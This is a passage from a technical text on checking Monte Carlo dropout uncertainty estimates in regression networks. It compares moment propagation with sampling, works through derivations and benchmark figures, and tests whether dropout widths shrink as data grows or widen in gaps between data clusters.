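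Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020) proved in *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks* that in a network with random weights, the weighted inputs to the units become Gaussian and uncorrelated under dropout as the layers grow without limit. They then trained a network with seven hidden layers of 1,000 units to classify images of clothing, and ran 30,000 passes on single images. In the last hidden layer, only about 40% of the units had a Gaussian distribution. Another 40% were skewed, and 20% had exponential tails, with extreme values much more common than in a Gaussian. Shuffling the trained weights gave results like those of a random network, so the difference came from the arrangement of the weights, not their sizes. In the trained network, the correlations did not fall to zero as the layers got wider.

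Sicking and colleagues also found that the tails were weaker on training images than on test images, and strongest on artificial blends of two images. Their network was a classifier with tanh units, so the percentages may not carry over to a ReLU regression network. The pattern is still a reason to be careful with a test conducted mostly among the training data, where the Gaussian assumption may be most accurate.

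The independence assumption failed in one large network. In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) applied a similar method to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Their maps of uncertain regions looked much like the sampled ones, but the calculated uncertainty was far too small, with an average difference equal to 93.7% of the average sampled variance. They attribute this to the distance between the last dropout layer and the output, over which the correlations the method ignores build up. Ahle and colleagues likewise call the independence assumption "too restrictive" to offer any gain over ordinary sampling.

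The remedy is to carry the full table of covariances between units. A dropout layer multiplies each covariance between two different units by $(1-p)^2$. A dense layer with weight matrix $W$ turns the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. For a ReLU, Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived an exact series for Gaussian inputs. Its first term is

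$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j) \approx \Phi(r_i)\,\Phi(r_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j),$$

where $y$ is the input to the ReLU and $z$ the output. In their test on a pair of units with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the largest error was 0.02 with this term alone and 0.0004 with four terms.

With the full covariances, the variance estimated from 75,000 samples was on average 1.0% larger than the calculated variance in a random four-layer network and 1.6% larger in a random eight-layer network. The difference was under 1% in a trained image network. These experiments used noisy inputs instead of dropout, but the layers after dropout propagate its variance in the same way.

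For a layer of 256 units, the full calculation takes about as much work as several hundred passes. That is too slow for a self-driving car, but on a toy problem it takes only a moment and shows whether a disagreement with sampling comes from the neglected correlations. Ahle and colleagues found a faster compromise, which keeps each unit's variance and a few shared directions of variation. It takes as long as two or three passes, and they report that it matches the quality of 10 to 100 passes.

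*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks quantities that describe skewness and heavier tails, as well as means and covariances. For random ReLU networks of width $n$, the squared error in the mean output falls in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $K$ is the highest order tracked. The method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, so sampling is still the way to check its accuracy on a trained network.

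### How close the two widths must be

Sampling has an error of its own. Ahn and Fessler (2003), in *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation Estimators*, give a formula for a standard deviation estimated from Gaussian samples. Applied to $T$ passes, the relative error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(T-1)}} .$$

With $T = 30$, the standard error of the sampled width is 13% of the true dropout width. At a single input, the sampled width can easily be as much as 26% above or below the true width, so a bias of that size could go unnoticed in curves described as "comparable". Reducing the standard error to 5% takes 201 passes, and reducing it to 1% takes about 5,000.

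Ahle and colleagues say that people usually use ten or twenty passes, for which the formula gives errors of 24% and 16%. Postels and colleagues compared sampling with their calculation on Boston house prices, using the results of 10,000 passes as the reference. Even 500 passes gave a less accurate standard deviation than the calculation did. For the mean, sampling became more accurate than the calculation after little more than 100 passes.

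Exponential tails make the sampled width less reliable. If the outputs followed a double exponential distribution, reducing the error to 5% would take about 500 passes instead of 201.

A tester who can't run that many passes at every input can instead average the ratio of sampled to calculated variance over inputs. With 30 passes at each of 100 inputs, and fresh random choices of dropped units at each input, this measures the average ratio to within about 3%. The sampled variances should use $T-1$ in the denominator, because dividing by $T$ makes them 3% too small on average. Some programs reuse the same choices of dropped units at every input. This makes the plotted band look smooth, but the errors are then shared across the whole curve, so averaging does not remove them.

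A reasonable rule is to use at least 201 passes and expect the two widths to agree within 10%, or two standard errors, at nearly every input. A larger, consistent difference suggests a bug, correlations or a non-Gaussian distribution.

### Benchmark results

Brach and colleagues also compared the two methods on nine public regression datasets, with the one-hidden-layer network that Gal and Ghahramani had used. Sampling took 10,000 passes and between 2 and 31 seconds, against at most 0.05 seconds for moment propagation. The score was the negative log-likelihood on test data, for which lower is better. On six datasets the two methods were within 0.02 of each other. The table shows the other three, along with the scores that Postels and colleagues got on the same datasets:

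| Dataset | Brach and colleagues: sampling | Brach and colleagues: propagation | Postels and colleagues: sampling | Postels and colleagues: propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.95 | 2.01 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| Yacht | 2.35 | 2.11 | 2.32 | 2.10 |
| Naval | −4.36 | −3.60 | −4.36 | −3.64 |

The Naval gap of 0.76 means that sampling typically gave the correct answer about 2.1 times the probability density that moment propagation gave it. The standard errors are only 0.01, so the gap is not due to chance, although Brach and colleagues conclude in both papers that the scores do not differ significantly. They do treat Naval as a special case in the 2023 paper, because its output depends deterministically on the input and the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. Postels and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption may not hold when predictions are this accurate, or that the greater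 accuracy of sampling matters more.

Neglected correlations probably don't explain the gap, since Postels and colleagues carried the full covariances and still got nearly the same gap. The Gaussian assumption looks like the better explanation. Both groups replaced the 10,000 outputs with a single Gaussian. Brach and colleagues tried dropout rates as low as 0.005. At that rate, a network with 16 inputs and 50 hidden units, all subject to dropout, drops nothing in about 72% of passes, so the outputs pile up at one value, with occasional outliers. A Gaussian with the same variance is too low at the peak, which is where the right answer lies if the network fits the data almost perfectly. Two methods can therefore give the same mean and width but different distributions, and a plot of two bands would not show the difference.

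On Yacht, moment propagation scored better than the sampling it was meant to imitate, so here too likelihood is a poor test of fidelity.

### Agreement and correctness

The toy test shows that two ways of computing the spread caused by dropout give similar answers. It doesn't show that either matches the true uncertainty, because both start from the same trained weights and dropout rate. If the spread from dropout is three times too narrow, an accurate calculation of it will be too.

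Raising the dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.6 after training increases the spread from a single dropout layer, relative to the layer's mean output, by a factor of 1.87. Sampling and moment propagation would both show the increase and still agree. But the data haven't changed, so they provide the same evidence about the function as before.

Brach and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that the comparable widths indicate that their approach is useful for estimating epistemic uncertainty. In 2023 they say it is "equally useful" as sampling. The evidence supports the 2023 claim, at least roughly. The 2020 claim would also require evidence that the dropout width is itself a good estimate, since two methods can give similar widths that are both wrong.

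### Comparing the width with a reference inside the data range

The test still needs a reference width at inputs between −3 and 19, from which to compute the overconfidence ratio. The synthetic regression experiment of Izmailov and colleagues is a good example of how to obtain one. They generated the true function from a network whose weights were drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and added noise with standard deviation 0.02. They then ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the same prior and noise level, so the model was correct by construction. Two independent runs gave almost identical predictions, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the mean in both.

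For a Gaussian process there is a shortcut. Averaged over the $N$ training inputs, its posterior variance is exactly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\, d}{N}, \qquad d = \mathrm{tr}\big[K(K+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1}\big],$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix as before and $d$ is roughly the number of parameters that the data determine. With noise of 0.1, 1,000 training points and $d = 20$, the typical reference width is $0.1\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.014.

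The dropout width has a lower limit that can be compared with this. Suppose the last hidden layer has $H$ units followed by dropout, and the final output is $m$ on average, with an offset of $b$. Each unit contributes its value times its weight, and dropout removes the contributions at random. For a given $m$, the resulting variance is smallest when all the contributions are equal, so the width $s$ satisfies

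$$s \;\ge\; |m-b|\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)H}} .$$

Dropout in earlier layers can only add to this. With $p = 0.3$ and $H = 256$, the lower limit is 0.041 wherever the output is 1 away from the offset. That is almost three times the example's reference width of 0.014, and the formula does not include the number of training points. Sampling and moment propagation could therefore agree on a width that is much larger than the data justify.

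The formula also shows that the width among the data can follow the size of the output instead of the uncertainty. A tester should therefore plot the overconfidence ratio across the whole range and check whether it dips wherever the function is far from the offset, which is a sign of this effect.

Such a lower limit could also help explain the flat dropout width that Djupskås and colleagues found. Their experiments show why the reference itself needs checking. When they raised the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the Gaussian process's uncertainty among the data increased greatly, as the formula above predicts, but the Bayesian network's width hardly changed. The Bayesian network had to infer the noise level, so giving both models the known value would remove one possible reason for the disagreement.

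A ratio below 1 among the data makes wider intervals elsewhere harder to recognise. If the reference rises from 0.014 among the data to 0.05 away from them, it more than triples, but a dropout width that starts at 0.041 could reach 0.05 by rising only about a fifth.

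## Testing whether the interval narrows as data is added

The lower limit at the end of the last section does not depend on the number of training points, which is a reason to doubt that the dropout width narrows with more data. Three quick tests check whether it narrows for a particular network. In each, the tester trains the network, records the width at several inputs well inside the data, changes the training set, retrains from scratch and records the width again.

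| Test | Change to the training set | Width from a sound method |
|---|---|---|
| Growing sample | Four times as many independent observations | About half |
| Duplicated sample | Four copies of every observation | About half |
| Shifted targets | The same constant added to every target | Unchanged |

These answers come from exact Bayesian linear regression. Suppose the noise has a known variance $\sigma^2$ and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance $v$. The posterior covariance of the weights, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use as their starting point, is then

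$$\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{v} I\Big)^{-1} .$$

Four times as many similar inputs make $X^\top X$ about four times larger. Once the data outweigh the prior, this divides the variance by four and the width by two. Using four copies of the same data has the same effect, because each copy adds its own rows to $X$. The targets don't appear in the formula, so shifting them cannot affect the width. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) points out that in this model an extra observation never widens the interval at any input.

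Intervals from flexible models narrow more slowly, because the effective number of parameters ($d$ in the last section's formula for a Gaussian process) grows as more data reveals more detail. For these models, the reference posterior gives the factor by which the interval should narrow.

Duplicating the sample tests only whether the interval's width depends on the number of observations, because copies add no new information. A sound method still produces a narrower interval, since its likelihood treats every row as an independent observation. Accidental duplicates in real data are harmful for the same reason.

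### A network small enough to solve

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, work out what dropout does in a network with a single linear layer and no input. Its $K$ units each contribute a weight $w_k$, and the sum of the weights that survive dropout is an estimate of the mean of some numbers:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k w_k ,$$

where $d_k$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Ian Osband had made a similar argument in a workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), but with a mistake in the formula for the best weights. Verdoja and Kyrki correct it, as Osband and his co-authors had also done in 2018.

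For a given average output, equal weights produce the least variance, so training makes all the weights equal to some $w$. The number of surviving units is binomial, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = K(1-p)\,w, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[f] = Kp(1-p)\,w^2 .$$

The expected squared error on the data has three parts: the squared difference between $\mathbb{E}[f]$ and the target mean $\bar{y}$, the variance of $f$, and the scatter of the targets around $\bar{y}$. No choice of $w$ affects the scatter, so it has no influence on the solution. Setting the derivative of the other two parts to zero gives

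$$w = \frac{\bar{y}}{K(1-p)+p}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{K\,p(1-p)\,\bar{y}^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2} .$$

The variance depends on the number of units, the dropout rate and the target mean, but not on the sample size or the noise. Ten observations and ten million therefore give the same width if their means are equal. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean output gives $\sqrt{p/((1-p)K)}$, which is the lower limit from the last section.

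Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula using $K = 500$ and 3,200 targets with a mean of 10. They used two datasets, with noise standard deviations of 1 and 10, and estimated each variance from a million passes.

| Dropout rate | Predicted variance | Measured, noise 1 | Measured, noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

They attribute the differences to sampling noise, but a million passes should determine a variance to within a fraction of a percent, and the measured values are 8% to 52% too high. A more likely cause is that training on noisy targets left the weights slightly unequal, which raises the variance and would raise it more for the noisier dataset. Even so, ten times as much noise increased the width by only 8% to 15%, when the width should have grown tenfold. The experiment used one sample size, so it supports the formula's independence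 from noise more directly than its independence from $N$.

With a nearly flat prior, the correct width for a mean is its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. For noise $\sigma = 1$ and 3,200 observations, this is 0.018, while the dropout width at a rate of 0.2 is 0.22, about 13 times too large. With five observations the standard error is 0.45, so the same dropout width is about half what it should be. The two widths agree near $N = 20$, but only by coincidence, since with $\sigma = 10$ they would agree near $N = 2{,}000$.

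### Adding a constant to the targets

In the one-layer network the width is proportional to the size of $\bar{y}$, so it fails the third test. Suppose the targets are temperatures with a mean of 10 °C. Converting them to kelvin adds 273.15 to each and makes the width 28 times larger, although the measurements are the same. Subtracting 10 from every Celsius target would reduce the width to zero.

Verdoja and Kyrki found the same dependence in a larger, non-linear network with one input, trained on 32,000 samples. On noiseless functions, the band was wide where the function's value was large and narrow where it was small. A higher dropout rate widened the band everywhere. They expect the effect to be strongest when dropout comes just before the last linear layer, as it did here, and weaker when non-linear layers follow the last dropout layer.

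Those networks had no offset (also called a bias) in the last layer. With an offset, the network trained on noisy data around a constant value of 0.5 instead set its weights to zero and stored the constant in the offset. Dropout never removes the offset, so the width collapsed to zero. If the one-layer network had an offset, its best solution would likewise be $w = 0$ with the offset equal to $\bar{y}$, and its width would be zero even after two observations.

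An offset can also make a network pass the shift test without fixing the fault. If every target rises by $c$, raising the final offset by $c$ keeps every error the same without changing the other weights. The width will therefore stay the same if the final offset has no weight decay and training converges. Centring the targets before training has a similar effect. But the width still depends on how far the output is from the offset, so a tester should plot the overconfidence ratio even if the network passes the shift test. For the shift test, the tester should train the network exactly as its users will.

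### The duplicate-data lemma

The one-layer formula covers only one very simple network. Osband and colleagues prove a more general result about the second test. Take any network, any loss $\mathcal{L}$ and any penalty $R$ on the parameters $\theta$, and train at a fixed dropout rate by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{d}\big[\mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i \mid \theta, d)\big] + R(\theta),$$

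where $d$ is the random choice of dropped units. The lemma is that duplicating the dataset does not change the distribution of the network's outputs under dropout.

With $k$ copies of the data, every loss appears $k$ times in the sum, but the factor in front becomes $1/(kN)$, so the average is the same. The penalty is also the same, so the two objectives are the same function of $\theta$ and have the same minimisers. Since the dropout rate is fixed, the dropout masks have the same distribution, and so do the outputs.

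This applies to minimisers, and an actual training run can stop before reaching one. Training on four copies of the data for the same number of epochs takes four times as many steps, which could by itself change the interval's width. The tester should therefore keep the number of steps constant and repeat both runs from several random starts.

Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but they give an example of the damage such a width can do. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. It uses Thompson sampling, which here means running one pass for each machine and playing the one with the higher estimate. As evidence accumulates, the estimates should vary less and the agent should almost always choose the better machine. With dropout at a fixed rate, however, every unit estimating the better machine's payout can drop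 at once, and the agent then chooses the worse machine at least half the time. The chance of this is tiny for a large network, but it never shrinks, so the lost reward grows at least in proportion to the number of plays. With a reasonable posterior, the lost reward grows only about as fast as the logarithm of that number.

### Fresh data in larger networks

The lemma doesn't cover adding new observations, because they change the average loss. Osband and colleagues tested this case on a regression network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. The dropout band did not converge as they added data, whereas the spread of an ensemble trained on random resamples of the data behaved much more reasonably. They show this in a plot but report no measurements.

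In image classifiers, by contrast, Rosso and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty usually fell as a power of the amount of data. They trained networks at fixed dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5 on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a training set, with ten repetitions. Uncertainty rose, however, when they used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss.

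This is good evidence that a fixed dropout rate does not always mean fixed uncertainty, and Verdoja and Kyrki go too far when they say that the amount of training data does not affect the estimate. But Rosso and colleagues measure a classifier's epistemic uncertainty, which is different from the width of a dropout interval. They compute the entropy of the average class probabilities and subtract the average entropy of the individual passes. That difference can fall because the network has become more confident, even if dropout moves its internal scores as much as before. With two classes, passes that score 0 and 2 for one class give it probabilities of 0.50 and 0.88. Scores of 5 and 7 are just as far apart but give 0.993 and 0.999, because probabilities cannot exceed 1, a limit that regression outputs don't have.

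The growing-sample test is worth running on the actual network. On a log-log plot of interval width against sample size, a model with a fixed number of well-determined parameters should give a line with a slope of −1/2. A width that does not depend on the data gives a flat line.

### The reply from the Bayesian derivation

Defenders of dropout have a good reply to the lemma, and it has two parts.

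The first concerns weight decay. By the identity from the first section, $\lambda = (1-p)\,l^2/(2N\tau)$, so keeping the same prior and noise level requires reducing $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/N$. The lemma keeps $\lambda$ constant. With four copies of the data and the same $\tau$, the implied prior variance $1/l^2$ is then four times smaller, so the lemma compares two different Bayesian models. If the user instead keeps $l$ constant and calculates the noise variance from the identity, it appears to quadruple.

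Correcting the weight decay doesn't make the width narrow, however. In the one-layer network with the matching weight decay, the best weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\bar{y}}{K(1-p) + p + l^2/(N\tau)} .$$

The new term shrinks as data is added, which increases the weight and therefore the width. With $p = 0.2$, noise of 1 and a prior that gives the full network's output a standard deviation of 10, the dropout width is 0.221 after one observation and approaches 0.224 with unlimited data. The exact posterior's width falls from about 1 towards zero. Osband and colleagues note that the ratio of width to mean does not depend on the weight decay.

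The user should also fit the dropout rate to the data, because it is one of the quantities that define the approximate posterior. Gal makes this a condition of well-calibrated uncertainty. In Gal's analysis of Bayesian linear regression, the fitted weights do not vanish as $N$ grows if the rate is fixed, so the posterior keeps its spread. If the rate is fitted too, the best rate goes to zero in the limit of unlimited data, and the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point.

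Together, these points answer the lemma as an objection to the theory, which doesn't require the fixed dropout rate and fixed penalty that the lemma assumes. The lemma still applies to a network trained with both settings fixed. That was normal practice when *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) proposed a way to fit the rate automatically. The paper reports that the vast majority of computer vision models kept the rate at 0.5 because tuning it by hand was impractical.

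### Concrete Dropout

Concrete Dropout learns a dropout rate for each layer along with the weights. It minimises the variational objective from the first section, divided by $N$, so the data term becomes an average over training points and the KL term has a factor of $1/N$. For a layer with $K$ inputs and weights $\mathbf{M}$, the KL term is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\|\mathbf{M}\|^2 - K\,\mathcal{H}(p), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) .$$

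The first piece is weight decay. The second contains the entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$, which ordinary dropout training can omit because it is constant when $p$ is fixed. The entropy is largest at $p = 0.5$, so minimising the objective pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wider layers.

The data term pushes the dropout rate towards zero, because dropping units adds variance to the output, and that variance adds directly to the expected squared error. The entropy term pushes the rate up, but it is multiplied by $1/N$ and the data term isn't. Its relative weight therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, and the rate falls.

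Gradient descent needs one more device, because a unit that is either on or off does not respond smoothly to a small change in $p$. Gal and colleagues replace the on-or-off choice with

$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\tfrac{1}{t}\big[\log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + \log\tfrac{u}{1-u}\big]\Big),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and multiply the unit by $1-z$. At their setting of $t = 0.1$, most values of $z$ are close to 0 or 1, but $z$ changes smoothly with $p$. The name comes from the Concrete distribution, which $z$ follows.

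The objective makes the width respond to the data, though not necessarily by the right amount. The one-layer network shows this, because its best rate has a simple equation. With the mean output close to $\bar{y}$ and the small effect of weight decay left out, the two forces balance when

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{N\tau\,\bar{y}^2}{2K^2(1-p)^2} .$$

For $K = 500$, $\bar{y} = 10$ and noise of 1, this gives:

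| Observations | Correct width | Fitted rate | Width at the fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.496 | 0.44 |
| 3,200 | 0.018 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| 32,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0016 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.000000002 | 0.00002 |

The fitted width is 14 times too large at 3,200 observations and more than 100 times too small at 100,000. When the dropout rate $p$ is near zero, the gradient of the entropy term grows only as $\log(1/p)$, so $p$ has to fall exponentially with $N$ to keep the balance, while the correct width falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Real networks have more layers and may not behave this neatly, but the example supports a warning from Osband and colleagues that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on its error relative to exact inference.

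### The test on a straight line

Gal and colleagues tested the effect of adding data using samples from $y = 2x + 8$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on datasets of 10 to 10,000 points, three times each, and measured the epistemic uncertainty on test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 in every layer and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 at 10,000 points. Epistemic uncertainty also fell, and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1.

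So the width shrank as data was added, as it should. The paper compares the noise estimate with the true noise, but it has no reference value for the epistemic part. Gal's thesis contains an earlier run of the same experiment, in which most of the dropout rates ended lower, between 0.1 and 0.2. The epistemic standard deviation still stayed between about 0.5 and 1.2 at every sample size, so it fell by a factor of 2.4 at most. For a straight line with two unknown parameters, the typical standard error is $\sqrt{2/N}$, which falls from 0.45 to 0.014 over the same range, a factor of 32. A flexible network should be more uncertain than a straight line, but even if the data determined 100 parameters, the width at 10,000 points would be 0.1. The width in the thesis run narrowed with more data but was still at least about 0.5, which is far too large.

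The learned dropout rates also fell with more data in two other experiments. On images of handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew, while the rates in later layers changed much less. In a simulation where an agent learns to balance a pendulum on a cart, both the rates and the epistemic uncertainty fell as the agent collected more episodes. All of these tests measure uncertainty on data similar to the training data, and Concrete Dropout can still fail on data far from it.

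A tester who repeats the growing-sample test with Concrete Dropout needs to reset two coefficients for every dataset. The published code gives fixed default values to the weight penalty, which should be $l^2/(\tau N)$, and the entropy coefficient, which should be $2/(\tau N)$. If the tester keeps these defaults, the whole penalty is again the same function of $\theta$ for every $N$, where $\theta$ now includes the dropout rates. The duplicate-data lemma then applies to Concrete Dropout too, so copying the dataset changes neither the learned rates nor the interval width.

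## Testing the gap between two groups of data

A network's dropout width can be reasonable among its training points but far too small between two groups of them. To check for this, the tester leaves a gap in the middle of the training inputs and sees whether the width rises there. If the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, with dropout on that layer only, the tester knows before training that the width cannot peak in the gap. Deeper networks can produce a peak, but dropout training usually doesn't lead to one.

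### Procedure

These steps follow Foong and colleagues, whose two-cluster dataset appeared earlier as a case where the reference widens in the gap.

1. Generate two tight clusters of training inputs with nothing between them. Foong and colleagues centred theirs at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) in a two-dimensional input space, though one dimension also works.
2. Compute the reference width with a matching prior and noise level. If it is flat across the gap, change the dataset or the prior, because a flat dropout width would then be correct.
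3. Train the dropout network with the weight decay that corresponds to the same prior. The published networks had 50 ReLU units in each hidden layer, a dropout rate of 0.05 and a fixed noise standard deviation of 0.1. They trained for 100,000 steps on the full dataset.
4. Choose 300 evenly spaced inputs on a line through both clusters, here from (−1.2, −1.2) to (1.2, 1.2), and run 500 passes at each.
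5. Plot the dropout width and the reference width along the line, with the overconfidence ratio underneath.

With 500 passes, the standard error of each width is about 3%, so a real peak in the gap should be easy to see.

Suppose the reference width is 0.10 at the clusters and 1.0 midway between them, while the dropout width is 0.15 at the clusters and 0.10 midway. The overconfidence ratio is then 0.67 at the clusters and 10 midway. A simpler measure, which can be calculated without a reference, is the width midway divided by the larger of the widths at the two clusters. It is 0.67 for this dropout network and 10 for exact inference.

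### Why one hidden layer cannot peak in the gap

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output,

$$f(x) = \sum_i d_i\, w_i\, \psi(a_i(x)) + b, \qquad a_i(x) = u_i \cdot x + v_i ,$$

where $\psi$ is the ReLU and $d_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the values $a_i(x)$ are the same in every pass and only the $d_i$ vary. They vary independently, so the variances of the terms add up:

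$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\, \psi(a_i(x))^2 .$$

Rescaling by $1/(1-p)$ changes the factor in front to $p/(1-p)$ and nothing else.

A function is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. The squared ReLU is convex, since it is zero for negative $a$ and $a^2$ for positive $a$. Each $a_i$ changes at a constant rate along any line through the input space, so $\psi(a_i(x))^2$ is convex along that line too. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. For any input $r$ on the segment between $x_1$ and $x_2$, therefore,

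$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \max\{\mathrm{Var}[f(x_1)],\ \mathrm{Var}[f(x_2)]\} ,$$

and the same holds for the width, which is the square root. Foong and colleagues proved this result. If the width is 0.05 at one cluster and 0.08 at the other, it is at most 0.08 everywhere between them, however far apart they are.

The smallest example has two hidden units, one receiving $x$ and the other $-x$. Both output weights are 1, the offset is 0, the dropout rate is 0.5, and the program does not rescale after dropout. The data clusters are at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$.

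| Input | First unit | Second unit | Mean output | Dropout width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At $x = 1$, half the passes return 1 and half return 0, so the width is 0.5. At $x = 0$, the point furthest from the data, both units are already zero, so dropping them changes nothing and the width is 0. Adding a third hidden unit that always equals 1, with an output weight of 1, would raise the width to 0.71 at the clusters and 0.5 midway between them. If all the width came from constant units, the band would be flat, which is the best possible result when the band is equally wide at both clusters.

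Foong and colleagues also checked the limit numerically. They directly adjusted a dropout network with 50 hidden units to make its variance match a target curve with a peak in the gap, instead of training it the usual way. The closest fit was almost constant, too low in the middle and too high further out.

The proof holds for any training data, prior, optimiser or dropout rate, so changing these cannot help. It requires only that the output weights vary independently of one another, which remains true if every unit has its own learned dropout rate. Concrete Dropout on the hidden layer of such a network therefore has the same limit.

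Tanh units escape the theorem, because the square of tanh is not convex, but they don't escape by much. As $a$ increases, the squared tanh falls to zero and then rises again. Its value between two inputs on a line is therefore never above the larger of the two end values, and so never above their sum. Adding up the units gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(x_1)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(x_2)] .$$

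If both clusters have a width of 0.1, the width in the gap is at most 0.14.

### What exact inference does differently

A convex variance is a fault here because the reference for this ReLU network widens in the gap, but it isn't always a fault, since exact linear regression also has a convex variance.

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains why with a network of two ReLU units. The network's output consists of straight segments joined at two kinks, one for each unit. If the data lie in two clusters, the kinks can be almost anywhere between them, as long as the slopes change so that the curve still passes through both. HMC draws many such curves, which agree at the data and differ in the gap. For the slopes to change with the kinks, the weights must depend strongly on one another.

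Dropout on the hidden units can delete a kink but cannot move it, and the effect of a deletion grows with distance from the kink. If the kink is in the gap, deleting it changes the curve more at the cluster on the far side than in the gap.

A small calculation shows how much the dependence matters. Suppose three hidden units have the values $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$, and their output weights are $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, where $z$ is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Together they make a tent of height $z$ over the gap from −1 to 1 and cancel exactly everywhere else. Now give the three weights the same standard deviations but make them independent:

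| Input | Width, weights moving together | Width, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.10 |

Foong, Li and colleagues confirmed this by experiment. They trained the first layer of a ReLU network in the ordinary way, fixed it, and then did exact Bayesian linear regression on the output weights, which allows those weights to depend on each other. The width still rose in the gap, so fixing the first layer does not prevent the rise. When they forced the output weights to be independent, the width was convex.

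Applying dropout to the inputs as well changes the theorem, because the $a_i$ then vary from pass to pass and the variance need not be convex. This extra variation vanishes at the origin, since zeroing an input that is already zero has no effect. Foong and colleagues show that, for any set of points surrounding the origin, the variance at the origin is at most the largest variance among those points. This bound often applies in the middle of the data, because most users centre their inputs.

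### What two hidden layers make possible

The restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that, for any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1, a wide enough two-hidden-layer ReLU network can match any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function at the same time, as closely as required over a bounded region. The result requires that dropout not be applied to the inputs.

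Their proof builds the network. The units of the first hidden layer form two separate groups, one for computing a value $M(x)$ and the other for computing $S(x)$. Dropout disturbs both values, but averaging over many copies of each group makes the disturbance as small as necessary. The second hidden layer then has two jobs:

- Many identical units carry $M(x)$, which is the target mean plus a constant that keeps it positive. Each has a small output weight, so dropping a few of them barely changes the prediction, and the output offset removes the constant.
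- Two identical units carry $S(x)$, with output weights of 1 and −1. They cancel when a pass keeps both or drops both. When a pass drops just one, the output moves up or down by $S(x)$.

The pair adds nothing to the mean and contributes a variance of $2p(1-p)S(x)^2$. To get a target variance $h(x)$, the network needs

$$S(x) = \sqrt{\frac{h(x)}{2p(1-p)}} .$$

With a dropout rate of 0.05 and a target width of 0.5 in the middle of the gap, $S$ is 1.62 there and close to zero at the clusters.

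The theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input, and this example shows that these can be a poor guide to how the outputs are distributed. In 90.5% of passes the pair has no effect, and in the rest it moves the output up or down by 1.62. The standard deviation is exactly 0.5, but a 90% interval from the percentiles of the passes would have zero width, because fewer than 5% of passes fall on either side of the unchanged output.

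The theorem also depends on the network's width. If $I$ units carry $M$, they leave an uncertainty width of $|M|\sqrt{p/((1-p)I)}$, the same expression as the lower limit in the test with plentiful data. With $M = 1$, this is 0.032 for 50 units, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 527 units. Even so, 50 units per layer were enough to match the peaked target when Foong and colleagues repeated their direct fit with two hidden layers.

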